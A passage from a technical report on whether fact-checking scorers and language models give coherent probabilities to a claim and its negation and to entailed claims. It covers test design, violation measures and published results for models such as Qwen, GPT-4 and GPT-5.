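The two support scores add up to 0.60, which equals 1 − N(A), so they are coherent. If the scorer had given the second claim a support score of 0.25, the sum would be 0.80, which is closer to 1 but breaks the rule, because support for the negation should equal the 0.05 for refutation of the first claim. The rule also keeps the two support scores from adding up to more than 1, so 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation is still an error.

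The scores for a statement about the evidence and its negation must still sum to 1. If "the document supports the claim" scores 0.55, then "the document does not support the claim" scores 0.45. That 0.45 combines 0.05 for the document supporting the claim's negation and 0.40 for it supporting neither. The correct score for a question containing "not" may therefore be 0.05 or 0.45, depending on whether "not" applies to the claim or to the word "support".

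The evidence has to stay the same for the claim and its negation because "not enough information" is a property of a claim and its evidence together (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*). A fact-checker that searches separately for each may find different documents, so its scores can break the rule even if it judges every document correctly.

### When missing evidence refutes a claim

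Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and used another model to check the articles' claims. They instructed the checker never to treat missing evidence as refuting a claim. For articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to settle from Wikipedia. A checker with only two verdicts would have labelled the last two groups "not supported", and a reader could have taken nearly a third of the claims for errors.

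A model may not follow a rule in its prompt. Saeed and Razniewski gave a human annotator 99 of the checker's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and the annotator classed only 24 of the claims as refuted. So the annotator disagreed with at least nine of the checker's 33 refutations.

Missing evidence can sometimes justify a "no". If a name is missing from a ship's complete passenger list, that is good evidence that the person was not a passenger. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state in *When Absence Is Evidence* that absence justifies a "no" when the evidence is complete for some range of cases and that range includes everything the question asks about. In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the phrase does not appear in a list of titles. If the list is the index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top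 20 results of a keyword search, or the index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

Three fairly small models were tested on 2,500 pairs of cases that shared the same question and facts and differed only in how complete the evidence was. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37.2%, 40.8% and 76.0% of the cases where the answer was unknown. Explaining the rule in the prompt reduced these figures to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest proportional improvement, made the opposite error more often. It wrongly answered "unknown" in 19.6% of the cases where "no" was justified, up from 11.8%.

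A negation test can expose a checker that treats a claim as refuted whenever the document doesn't address it. Given the document about fish, such a checker refutes both "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge did not open in 1932". The two refutation scores then add up to 2, when they should add up to at most 1.

### Judges that avoid the non-committal verdicts

Some fact-checking schemes have a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. This verdict should have the same probability for a claim and its negation, and the probabilities of the four verdicts should add up to 1.

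Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied how often language models acting as judges choose "supported" or "refuted" when two non-committal verdicts are also available. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that annotators gathered. On 150 claims that the annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence, a panel of three models chose "supported" or "refuted" 18.7% of the time. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. On 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence, the panel took a side 17% of the time and the newer models 8.6% to 28.6% of the time.

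The prompt had steered the models toward "conflicting", with an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to a refutation and three worked examples that ended in that verdict. When Xu used a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the newer models took a side on roughly 60% of the conflicting claims.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

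Two of the models often took a side even though they could recognise the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models failed validity checks that Xu had fixed beforehand, so the question remains open for them. All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has measured how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

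The rule for negated claims would not necessarily reveal this fault. A judge that answers "refuted" for the claim about masks and "supported" for its negation follows the rule. The rule might also miss the fault in a classifier that Qiu and colleagues trained on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood for missing evidence. The classifier labelled such placeholders without error, but on 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but insufficient, it never returned "not enough information" and gave that verdict an average probability of 0.013. The three probabilities still added up to 1. When Qiu and colleagues trained the classifier on passages that closely resembled the claim without settling it, it labelled 69.1% of the 54 cases correctly.

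Judges can also withhold a verdict too often, at least by the annotators' standard. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines fifteen cases in which a judge answered "not enough information" despite having all the evidence that annotators had considered decisive. Half of those from AVeriTeC concerned claims that came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators counted that origin as refuting the claim, while the judge answered that the passages did not mention the event itself. The judge's standard of proof seems to have been stricter, and the paper treats the choice between the two standards as labelling policy. Either policy is compatible with the rule, provided the scorer applies the same policy to the claim and its negation.

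### Pairs that only look like a claim and its negation

"The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" cannot both be true, but both are false if the soup is lukewarm. Logicians call such claims contraries, and call a claim and its exact negation contradictories. The probabilities of contraries should add up to at most 1, so scores of 0.2 and 0.1 can be coherent.

Contraries can easily get into a test when a person or language model writes the negations freely. They might negate "the drug raises blood pressure" as "the drug lowers blood pressure", which leaves out the possibility that the drug has no effect.

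The word "not" causes a similar problem because its scope in English is often ambiguous. Suppose a report says "all the witnesses did not agree", which may mean that not all of them agreed or that none did. Let the probability be 0.3 that all agreed, 0.5 that only some did and 0.2 that none did. "All the witnesses agreed" then scores 0.3. The ambiguous sentence scores 0.7 on the first reading, for a total of 1, and 0.2 on the second, for a total of 0.5. A scorer that adopts the second reading therefore gives both sentences low scores without making an arithmetic error.

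Testers can avoid this by writing "it is not the case that all the witnesses agreed". The wording is clumsy, but it negates the whole claim.

### Claims that may be neither true nor false

A claim and its exact negation may both score low if the claim is neither true nor false. The earlier derivation of complementarity used the step that "A" is not true if and only if not-A. That step fails in this case, because "A" is not true, but neither is its negation.

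"The mayor has stopped smoking" presupposes that the mayor used to smoke, and "the mayor has not stopped smoking" normally does too. Philosophers disagree about what happens if she never smoked. On Bertrand Russell's approach, the first sentence is false and the second has two readings. It is false if it means that she used to smoke and still does, and true if it only denies the first sentence. P. F. Strawson thought that when a presupposition fails, the question of whether the sentence is true or false does not arise. Suppose the probability is 0.06 that she smoked and stopped, 0.04 that she still smokes, and 0.90 that she never smoked. "She has stopped" then scores 0.06. Its negation scores 0.94 if it is a plain denial, but 0.04 if it presupposes that she used to smoke.

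A vague claim and its negation can also both score low, even when no fact is missing. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that a man is clearly tall, 0.2 that he is clearly not tall, and 0.5 that he is borderline. Three-valued logic gives a borderline claim and its negation the same third value, "neither". If the score is the probability of being *true*, "he is tall" scores 0.3 and "he is not tall" scores 0.2.

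Under supervaluationism, a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, such as setting the limit for "tall" at 176 cm, 178 cm or 180 cm. It is false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. This gives the same scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The two theories differ over "he is tall or he is not tall". This sentence is true wherever we set the limit, so it scores 1 under supervaluationism. In the usual three-valued logics it is "neither" in the borderline cases, so it scores only 0.5. A tester who checks only the claim and its negation cannot tell which theory a scorer follows.

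Claims about the future are an older case. Aristotle asked whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today. Some philosophers answer that it is neither, and would score both it and its negation at 0 for truth today. But a forecast usually gives the probability that a claim will *turn out* true. By the day after tomorrow, there will either have been a battle or not, so the forecasts for the claim and its negation should add up to 1, even if neither is true today. An exception is a question that may be void. If the organisers abandon a match, for instance, the rules of a forecasting contest may count neither "the home team wins" nor its negation as correct.

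The T-schema needs a restriction if some sentences are meaningless. Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, affirms its instances only for meaningful sentences and counts meaningless ones as not true. In his system, a compound sentence is meaningful exactly when its parts are, so the negation of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless, and both should score 0. Weaver designed the system for sentences that refer to their own truth, such as the liar sentence. Applying it to sentences with failed presuppositions requires assuming that they are meaningless too. That assumption is doubtful, because we understand what it would take for the mayor to have stopped smoking.

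### Measuring "neither" inside language models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. For the third class they used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model cannot have learned anything about. They say earlier probes assume that the probability of a claim is 1 minus the probability of its negation, and they reject this assumption. They define a statement as "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation.

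This definition does not require giving up complementarity. If "enough support" means a probability of at least 0.7, a claim and its negation can both fall short at 0.5 each and still add up to 1. Their results are better evidence against two-class probes than against complementarity, because those probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. In the 16 models they tested, the internal directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. This is not very surprising, because each direction had to separate one class from two others.

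Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used this probe on 12 models to measure how well a belief P holds up when the model considers it together with another statement x. They call a belief more stable the more often its support stays above a threshold across all the statements x that the model does not disbelieve. To estimate this support, they probed sentences of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopted, such a sentence has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case it is "neither". This gives four constraints on the probabilities:

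- "Given x, P" is true with at most the probability that P is true.
- "Given x, P" is false with at most the probability that P is false.
- "Given x, P" is neither with at least the probability that x is false.
- "Given x, P" is neither with at most the probability that P is neither plus the probability that x is false.

For a card drawn at random from an ordinary pack, let P be "the card is a spade" and x be "the card is black". "Given x, P" is true with probability 0.25, false with probability 0.25 and neither with probability 0.5. The conditional probability of a spade given a black card is 0.5, because it excludes red cards. Dies and colleagues deliberately include them, so their estimate is not a conditional probability in the usual sense.

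For every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of the measured pairs met all four constraints exactly. But most violations were small. The typical correction needed per probability was 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for definitions of words.

None of the four constraints relates a claim to its negation, so the 0.21% does not measure how often models violate negation complementarity, even in its three-valued form. A test of that form would check that "true" for A has the same probability as "false" for not-A, and that "neither" has the same probability for both. The probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" add up to 1 for each statement because the probe's final step ensures this, so their sum is uninformative.

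### Choosing the rule before testing

The choice depends on what the score is supposed to express and on how the two claims are related:

| What the scorer reports | Pair of claims | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of truth | Exact negations, one of which must be true | Scores add up to 1 |
| Probability of truth | Contraries, or claims that may be neither true nor false | Scores add up to at most 1 |
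| Probability that given evidence supports the claim | Exact negations | Scores add up to at most 1 |
| Probabilities of three verdicts on given evidence | Exact negations | "Supported" and "refuted" swap, "not enough information" stays the same |

A tester can first check the scorer's prompt or documentation, which should state whether a low score means "false" or only "not shown to be true". If it doesn't, the tester has to infer the meaning from how the score is used. A program that deletes low-scoring claims as false treats the score as a probability of truth, so the stricter requirement in the first row applies, but if the program sends those claims to a human for more research, the score may only need to measure support.

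The tester then has to inspect the claims, rewrite each negation as "it is not the case that ...", and set aside claims with doubtful presuppositions or borderline words. For forecasts, the question should also state how it will be resolved if the event is cancelled.

The developer has to choose which requirement applies before anyone sees the scores. If the scores for a claim and its negation add up to 0.6, that is an error under the first requirement but acceptable under the second and third. A developer who chooses afterwards can therefore always explain the missing 0.4 as "not enough information".

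## Do scorers give a claim and its negation complementary scores?

Most scorers tested so far do not give a claim and its negation scores that add up to 1, but the size of the error varies widely. In tests published in 2026, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.29 for one readout of a language model, 0.06 for a system trained to output probabilities, and almost nothing for GPT-5. Some of this variation comes from the tests themselves.

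### Building a negation test

A negation test needs pairs of exact opposites. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr paired the question of whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 with the question of whether half or less will be. The Senate has 100 seats, so "under half" would have left out the case of exactly 50 women.

The form of the question matters too. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaMa-2 70b appears to contradict itself, answering "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". The model may have treated the second question as another way of asking the first, because English speakers often use "Is it not ...?" to suggest that the answer is yes. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking "Is it true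 that the label is not entailment?", which differs from their positive question only by the word "not".

The tester has to ask about the claim and its negation in separate sessions, because a model that can see it gave a claim 70% can simply subtract from 100 to score the negation. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both, the share of pairs that missed by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. That may be a good way to use a model, but it measures whether the model can keep one piece of text consistent. Software that sends a scorer one claim at a time doesn't get this benefit. Seeing the questions together does not help every scorer, though. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all its questions about an item in a single shuffled request, its average violation was the same as with separate requests.

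Finally, the tester submits every request at least twice. Many scorers give slightly different scores to identical requests, so without repeats the tester can't tell a small violation from noise.

### Three measures and a noise floor

The basic quantity is the total of the two scores minus 1. Here it is for three invented pairs:

| Claim | Score | Score of negation | Total minus 1 | Same side of 0.5? |
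|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.05 | no |
| The ferry carries cars | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 | yes, both below |
| The tower is over 100 metres tall | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | yes, both above |

The *mean absolute violation* ignores the signs, so it is (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.217. The *mean signed violation* keeps them, so it is (0.05 − 0.30 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.017. The signed figure alone would make this scorer look almost coherent, because the errors on the ferry and the tower cancel out. It is useful alongside the absolute figure, though, because if the two are nearly the same size, the scorer usually errs in one direction, and someone may be able to find out why.

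The third measure is the share of pairs with both scores on the same side of 0.5, which is two out of three here. It shows how often a program with a cut-off at 0.5 would accept both statements or reject both. For a scorer that answers only "true" or "false", this share equals the mean absolute violation, because each pair's sum differs from 1 by either 0 or 1. The measure is cruder for graded scores, because it leaves out a pair like 0.95 and 0.45, whose sum is off by 0.40, but counts a pair like 0.49 and 0.49, whose sum is off by 0.02.

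To estimate the noise floor, suppose the tester asks about the tower again and gets 0.66 and 0.60. The total was 1.30 the first time and is now 1.26, a difference of 0.04. Because both totals are noisy, their difference varies more than either total does, by a factor of √2 if the noise in the two rounds is independent. The tester therefore divides 0.04 by √2, which gives about 0.028, then does the same for every other pair and averages the results. This average estimates the mean absolute violation of a scorer that is coherent apart from its noise. It is exact if the noise is normally distributed and approximate otherwise.

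### Jev against Qwen

Li and colleagues used these measures to compare Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Their 160 items consist of 100 premise–hypothesis pairs and 60 medical research questions with passages from a study. Each item has three possible labels, with one pair of questions per label, which makes 480 question pairs. The researchers renamed the medical labels from "yes", "no" and "maybe" to "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking "is the label not no?".

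Every question stated that exactly one of the three labels applies. "The label is neutral" and "the label is not neutral" are therefore exact opposites even where the evidence is thin, so a lack of information does not justify a low total for the two scores.

They got scores from Qwen in two ways, from the first token of its answer and from a probability it wrote down, and they turned off its option to reason before answering.

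| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed violation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The two readouts of Qwen err in opposite directions. Under the first-token readout, Qwen rejects both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", its average score is 0.11 when the question is whether the label applies and 0.42 when the question is whether it does not, which sums to 0.53 instead of 1. When Qwen states probabilities, with the same weights and on the same questions, it tends to accept both statements. If the inconsistency were in an underlying judgment about the items, one would expect both readouts to show it in the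 same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that it is partly a property of the readout. A report that "Qwen is incoherent by 0.29" therefore describes the model together with the method used to get numbers out of it.

The stated probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to within 0.1 of 1 more often than Jev's do, but when they fall outside that range, they miss by much more. This is because they are coarse. The 960 stated answers took only eight values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. A model that gives one statement 0.95 and the other 0.05 gets a total of exactly 1 without any fine judgment, but if it gives both 0.95, the total is off by 0.90.

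Jev and the stated probabilities have the same signed violation, +0.054, but they get there differently. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so coherent scores for the three plain statements must average 1/3, and those for the three negations must average 2/3, whichever label is correct. The researchers could therefore see which kind of question caused the error without knowing any correct label:

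| Average score minus coherent average | Plain statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.095 | −0.169 |
| Qwen, stated probability | +0.009 | +0.046 |

Jev scores plain statements too high and gets the negations nearly right on average. Qwen's stated probabilities show the reverse. The usual summary figure is identical for both systems, but a developer correcting them would have to start with different questions for each. The researchers added this breakdown after their main analysis and call it exploratory.

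### What the controls rule out

Li and colleagues tested whether Jev might look coherent only because its scores are confident. Correct scores close to 0 and 1 for a claim and its negation always sum to nearly 1. The test used the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the plain statement scores within 0.10 of each other. On these pairs, Jev's mean violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, a gap of 0.229, which was the same as on the full set.

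Near-double negatives such as "the label is not contradiction" could also have distorted the result, since a model might misread them. Leaving out the labels "contradiction" and "negative" widened the gap between Jev and Qwen. Jev's violation fell slightly to 0.057, while Qwen's rose to 0.385 because Qwen had been most coherent on those two labels.

The choice of readout matters more. Jev's advantage is 0.229 against the first-token readout but 0.058 against the stated probabilities, so a benchmark that used only first tokens would make the gap look about four times as large.

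Variation between repeated runs explains little of the violation. Jev gave identical answers to a repeated question only 39% of the time, but the answers differed by just 0.012 on average. Its violation was 0.064, and its noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of that. Averaging the two rounds reduced the violation only to 0.063. Qwen's first-token readout, repeated on 20 items, had a noise floor of 0.006.

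Jev's violations are real, and they are largest for scores near 0.5, where they can do most harm to a program with a cut-off at 0.5. Its mean violation was 0.142 when its score for the plain statement was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when the score was at least 0.4 from 0.5. Qwen's first-token violations hardly depended on confidence, at 0.296 and 0.272 in the same two groups. In many cases, Qwen's first-token readout gave a label a score near 0 but also gave a score well below 1 to the statement that the label did not apply.

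Difficult items don't seem to be the main cause either. The two systems largely agreed on which labels were likely (their scores for the plain statements had a rank correlation of 0.87), but the sizes of their violations had a correlation of only 0.18. On the premise–hypothesis pairs, Qwen was less coherent where human annotators had disagreed more, but the researchers found no such link for Jev.

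### The missing paraphrase control

A scorer that changes its answer whenever someone rewords a question will also break negation complementarity, even if it has no special trouble with negation. To distinguish sensitivity to wording from trouble with negation, a tester has to reword the same statement without negating it and measure how much the score changes. Li and colleagues did not run this test, and they list its absence among the limitations of their study.

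Their data contain a partial substitute. They described the same possibility in two ways, as "the label is not entailment" and "the label is either neutral or contradiction", and did the same for the other labels. Jev's scores for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation violation of 0.064. They also cite an earlier audit of Jev, published as a code repository, which found negation violations of 0.016 in topic classification, no larger than the changes from rewording a question. Much of Jev's remaining error may therefore come from sensitivity to wording.

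This explanation is less likely for Qwen's first-token readout. Its scores for the two descriptions differed by 0.106, which is substantial but far less than 0.293.

Both systems are incoherent whether their errors come from negation or from changes in wording generally, because paraphrases must also get the same score. The missing control would still affect how a developer fixes the problem, since training a system on negated sentences would be a poor remedy if any change of phrasing caused the same error.

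The study also covers only one version of Jev, one language model with reasoning switched off, and English tasks with three labels. It cites other audits of Jev with quite different figures, including totals from 0.71 to 1.42, so 0.064 does not necessarily hold for Jev in general.

### Earlier tests on forecasts and facts

Fluri and colleagues ran their forecasting tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the tests are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took 175 questions from a public collection, leaving out any that would resolve before 2025 in case the models already knew the answers, and paired each with its negation. The models reasoned in writing before giving a probability. The researchers ran each question several times and used the median to reduce noise.

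The scores for a claim and its negation should sum to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo's sums were off by 0.34 on average, and more than half were off by over 0.2. The newer GPT-4 was far more coherent, with an average error of 0.10.

These tests did include paraphrases. For each of 104 questions, the researchers compared GPT-4's forecasts across four wordings and took the largest gap between any two. The average gap was 0.13, somewhat more than GPT-4's negation violation of 0.10. The figures are not quite comparable, since the largest of several gaps tends to exceed a single one. Still, they suggest that GPT-4's trouble with negated questions came at least partly from a general sensitivity to wording, which is also suspected in Jev's case.

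The instruction to write out the opposite question reduced GPT-4's negation violation from 0.10 to 0.06 but raised the average gap between paraphrases from 0.13 to 0.17. Fluri and colleagues call this a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve others. A scorer tuned until it passes the negation test may therefore be no more coherent in other respects.

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024), Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues begin by observing that a language model may respond differently when a query is reworded without a change in meaning. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models often contradict themselves when fact-checking queries contain "not", "and" or "or". Since rewording alone can change a response, contradictory verdicts on a claim and its negation do not by themselves show that the negation caused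 the contradiction.

### GPT-5 and human judges

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, obtained by far the best result. They reused a survey from shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, in which people estimated how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states. For each of 553 participants, they gave GPT-5, in a separate session, that person's age, sex, education and home state, the original instructions, and the same 78 questions. GPT-5 had to answer each question with a whole number from 0 to 100.

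The negation test checks whether the probabilities given to "Trump wins Ohio" and "Biden wins Ohio" add up to 1, and does the same for the two other states in each session. The human participants' totals differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5's errors add up to about seven percentage points across all 1,659 pairs.

It achieved this without answering 50 to everything. In Montana it rated Trump's chances 84 points above Biden's on average, and in Michigan it put Biden ahead by 39 points. Knowledge of the actual result doesn't seem to explain the complementarity, because the researchers detected no change in it when they asked about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028 in 100 further sessions.

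But GPT-5 had help that the earlier instructions on test design would rule out. To imitate human memory, the researchers let it see its seven most recent questions and answers. Every session began with the six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 rated the second candidate in a state, it could still see the number it had given the first and only had to subtract. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the length of this memory to matter little, but they did not vary it. People answered the same questions in one block and their answers were still far from complementary, which gives this expectation some support. However, a language model may be much better than people at using a number it can see.

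The two statements are also not exact negations, because a third candidate could win a state, so scores that added up to slightly less than 1 would have been coherent. This possibility hardly matters in American presidential elections, and it cannot explain a human average of 0.248.

A more demanding test uses sets of four combined outcomes, such as Trump winning both Ohio and Michigan, or Trump winning Ohio and Biden winning Michigan. The sum of GPT-5's four scores differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average. These questions came later in the session and in random order, so the number of earlier answers GPT-5 could still see varied. This makes it less plausible that subtraction explains all of this coherence. However, in 18.8% of its judgments about two outcomes together, GPT-5 rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts, which violates entailment monotonicity.

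GPT-5's more coherent scores may reflect how it was tested rather than progress in language models over time, since Qwen3.8-27B is the more recent model. GPT-5 could reason before answering, wrote its probabilities down, saw its earlier answers and was asked about two-candidate elections. Qwen could not reason first or see its earlier answers, and it wrote its probabilities down in only one of its two setups; in the other, they were read from its first token. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. The GPT-5 result does show that a language model can give complementary scores far from 50:50, which bears on a theoretical claim that such models must fail.

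### Is the failure built into language models?

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) argue that the way language models compute negation inevitably leads to "strong hallucinations". By this they mean errors that result from logical incoherence, so the answer is wrong whatever the facts are.

Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings of words that could come next.
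2. A claim and its negation are two of those strings.
3. If any other string has a probability above 0, the claim and its negation together have less than 1.
4. Any coherent assignment gives a claim and its negation exactly 1 together, so the model's probabilities differ from every coherent assignment.

They add a similar argument about logical truths. Each should have probability 1, but a model that gave one string probability 1 would have none left for the others.

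The probabilities a language model gives to a claim and its negation as continuations of a text need not sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to continuing a text with "the bridge opened in 1932" and 0.00002 to "the bridge did not open in 1932". The total is 0.00102. These are the probabilities that each sentence comes next, and both are low mainly because the text could continue in so many other ways. Hardly anyone who builds a truth scorer would use them as probabilities that the sentences are true.

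The proof doesn't cover the usual ways of reading a score from a model. A tester who asks two yes/no questions puts the model in two contexts, and the next-token probabilities add up to 1 in each context separately. The probability of "yes" after one question plus the probability of "yes" after the other can therefore be anything from 0 to 2. A probability that the model writes as text is even further from what the proof covers, because the written number can be 0.7 regardless of how likely the model was to write it.

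The newer results fit this objection. If probability leaking away to other strings were the cause, totals should fall below 1. Yet Qwen's stated probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 on average, and GPT-5's add up to almost exactly 1. (Jev's totals are also too high, but its design is secret, so it may not be a language model of the kind that the proof covers.)

Only Qwen's first-token readout errs in the predicted direction. Even there, the leak is not the cause, because this readout rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1. Before the rescaling, "yes" and "no" together already had at least 0.968 of the probability in half of the cases. When Li and colleagues dropped every pair in which the two words together had less than 0.8 for either the claim or its negation, Qwen's mean violation went from 0.293 to 0.292.

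Asher and Bhar also give a more general diagnosis that does not depend on the proof. A language model treats "not" as one more token mixed into its representation of the text, whereas in logic negation operates on the whole statement that follows. This could explain why a model gives too little weight to the word. But Qwen's first-token scores were even further below the coherent average for "the label is either neutral or contradiction" and similar statements (−0.232) than for the versions with "not" (−0.169). The difficulty seems to concern any statement that some *other* label applies, even one without a negative word.

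They therefore propose that the model score only the positive statement, and that a separate rule compute the negation's score as 1 minus that score. The model then needs no training on negated sentences, which are rare in the available data. They report that accuracy increased by 13% and 91% on two collections of premise–hypothesis pairs with negation.

For a truth scorer, this rule guarantees negation complementarity, but as with normalised ratings, passing the test then shows nothing about the model. Applying the rule also requires deciding which of two opposite statements is the positive one. That is easy if one of them contains "not", but neither "over half of the senators will be women" nor "half or fewer will be" does. Which one is chosen can change whether a statement is accepted. If a model scores two such statements at 0.7 and 0.6, treating the first as positive gives final scores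 of 0.7 and 0.3, while treating the second as positive gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both results are coherent, but a program with a cut-off at 0.5 would accept the first statement in one case and reject it in the other.

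## Do entailed claims score at least as high as the claims that entail them?

Entailed claims usually score at least as high as the claims that entail them, but not reliably. In tests published in 2026, language models scored a conjunction of two claims above one of the claims alone in 0% to about 19% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. In a test with two-step questions, the violation rate was 31%, but some of those violations may be due to sampling noise, and some of the pairs may not be entailments.

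### Where the pairs come from

There are four common ways to get pairs of claims in which the first entails the second:

| Source of the pair | Claim A | Claim B, which A entails |
|---|---|---|
| A combination and one of its parts | The ferry runs on Sundays and carries cars | The ferry carries cars |
| A specific and a general term | The animal on the slide is a flea | The animal on the slide is an insect |
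| A narrower and a wider range | The tower is over 120 metres tall | The tower is over 100 metres tall |
| A two-step question and its last step | Beethoven composed *Fidelio* and died in Vienna | Beethoven died in Vienna |

A tester can produce thousands of such pairs automatically, but many will be faulty unless someone checks them. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that a baby fitting inside a shoebox is plausible, while a person fitting inside one is not. "A baby fits inside a shoebox" entails "a person fits inside a shoebox" if each sentence means that at least one such individual fits, but not if the sentences are about babies and people in general, which is how most readers would take them. Sentences about one particular thing, such as the animal on the slide, avoid this problem.

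Some words, such as "not", reverse the direction of entailment. "The animal is a flea" entails "the animal is an insect", but "the animal is not an insect" entails "the animal is not a flea". A program that replaces specific words with general ones without checking the rest of the sentence will get the entailment backwards in these cases.

Entailment classifiers aren't reliable for selecting the pairs either, because people use the word "entails" loosely. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) treats entailment between ordinary sentences as a matter of degree. In its example, Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, and a model might give 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. If 0.85 is the probability of the conclusion given the premises, the conclusion's score only has to be at least 0.85 times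 the score of the premises together. Scores of 0.9 for the premises together and 0.8 for the conclusion are therefore coherent, since 0.85 × 0.9 is 0.765.

The safest pairs are those where the entailment follows from the question's own wording. Li and colleagues told the scorer that exactly one of three labels applies, so "the label is neutral" entails "the label is not contradiction" however the passage is read. Their ten questions about each item give 12 comparisons of this type.

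### Measuring a violation

The size of a violation is the larger of zero and t(A) − t(B), where A entails B. Here it is for three invented pairs:

| Claim A | Claim B | t(A) | t(B) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry runs on Sundays and carries cars | The ferry carries cars | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The animal is a flea | The animal is an insect | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| The tower is over 120 metres tall | The tower is over 100 metres tall | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |

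The mean violation is 0.06. In the pair about the ferry, at least one of the two scores must be off by 0.075 or more, because making the pair coherent requires changing at least one score by that much.

A tester can also report the share of pairs with a violation. That share is two out of three here, but one out of three if the tester ignores violations of up to 0.05, as Li and colleagues do. The tolerance matters because noise doesn't cancel out in this measure. Suppose a coherent scorer rates two claims equally, apart from random variation between requests. It will score A above B about as often as B above A, and each time A scores higher counts as a violation.

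The test is also lenient. A scorer that gives 0.10 to "the animal is a flea" and 0.99 to "the animal is an insect" passes regardless of the evidence. A scorer that returned random numbers would pass about half the time.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this kind of chance success. It turns a logical relation into a formula and calculates the formula's probability, treating the model's scores for its parts as independent. For "if A, then B" this probability is 1 − t(A) × (1 − t(B)). The formula is true in three of the four true/false combinations of A and B, so a model has to exceed 0.75 to do better than chance.

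This differs from measuring monotonicity. With t(A) = 0.3 and t(B) = 0.2, the result is 0.76, which beats chance even though A scores above B. Scoring both claims 0.5 satisfies monotonicity, but the result is exactly 0.75, which does not beat chance. The difference arises because the calculation assumes the two claims are independent, which is false when one entails the other.

Their scores also measure whether a word is an acceptable continuation of a text, not whether a claim is true. Raw next-word probabilities are low wherever many words would fit, so Richardson and colleagues correct for the number of plausible alternatives. For a small model, the correction raises the score of "airplane", as a continuation of a sentence about what a computer is not, from 0.0055 to 0.58. With raw probabilities, "flea" could score above "insect" merely because people tend to write the more informative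 word.

### Two-step questions

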